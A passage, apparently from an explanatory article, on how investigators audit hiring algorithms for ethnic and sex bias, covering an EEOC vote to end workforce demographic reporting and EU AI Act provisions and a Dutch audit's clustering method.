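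American investigators are also losing data they could use to find companies worth inspecting. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex* (2026). The reports covered employees but not applicants, so investigators could not use them to calculate selection rates.

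In the EU, ethnicity is sensitive data that employers often don't collect. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. The Dutch audit tried a tool that sorts people into clusters by their other characteristics and looks for clusters that the algorithm treats unusually. This can show an auditor where to look, but the auditor still needs data on ethnicity to establish that a badly treated cluster consists largely of one ethnic group.
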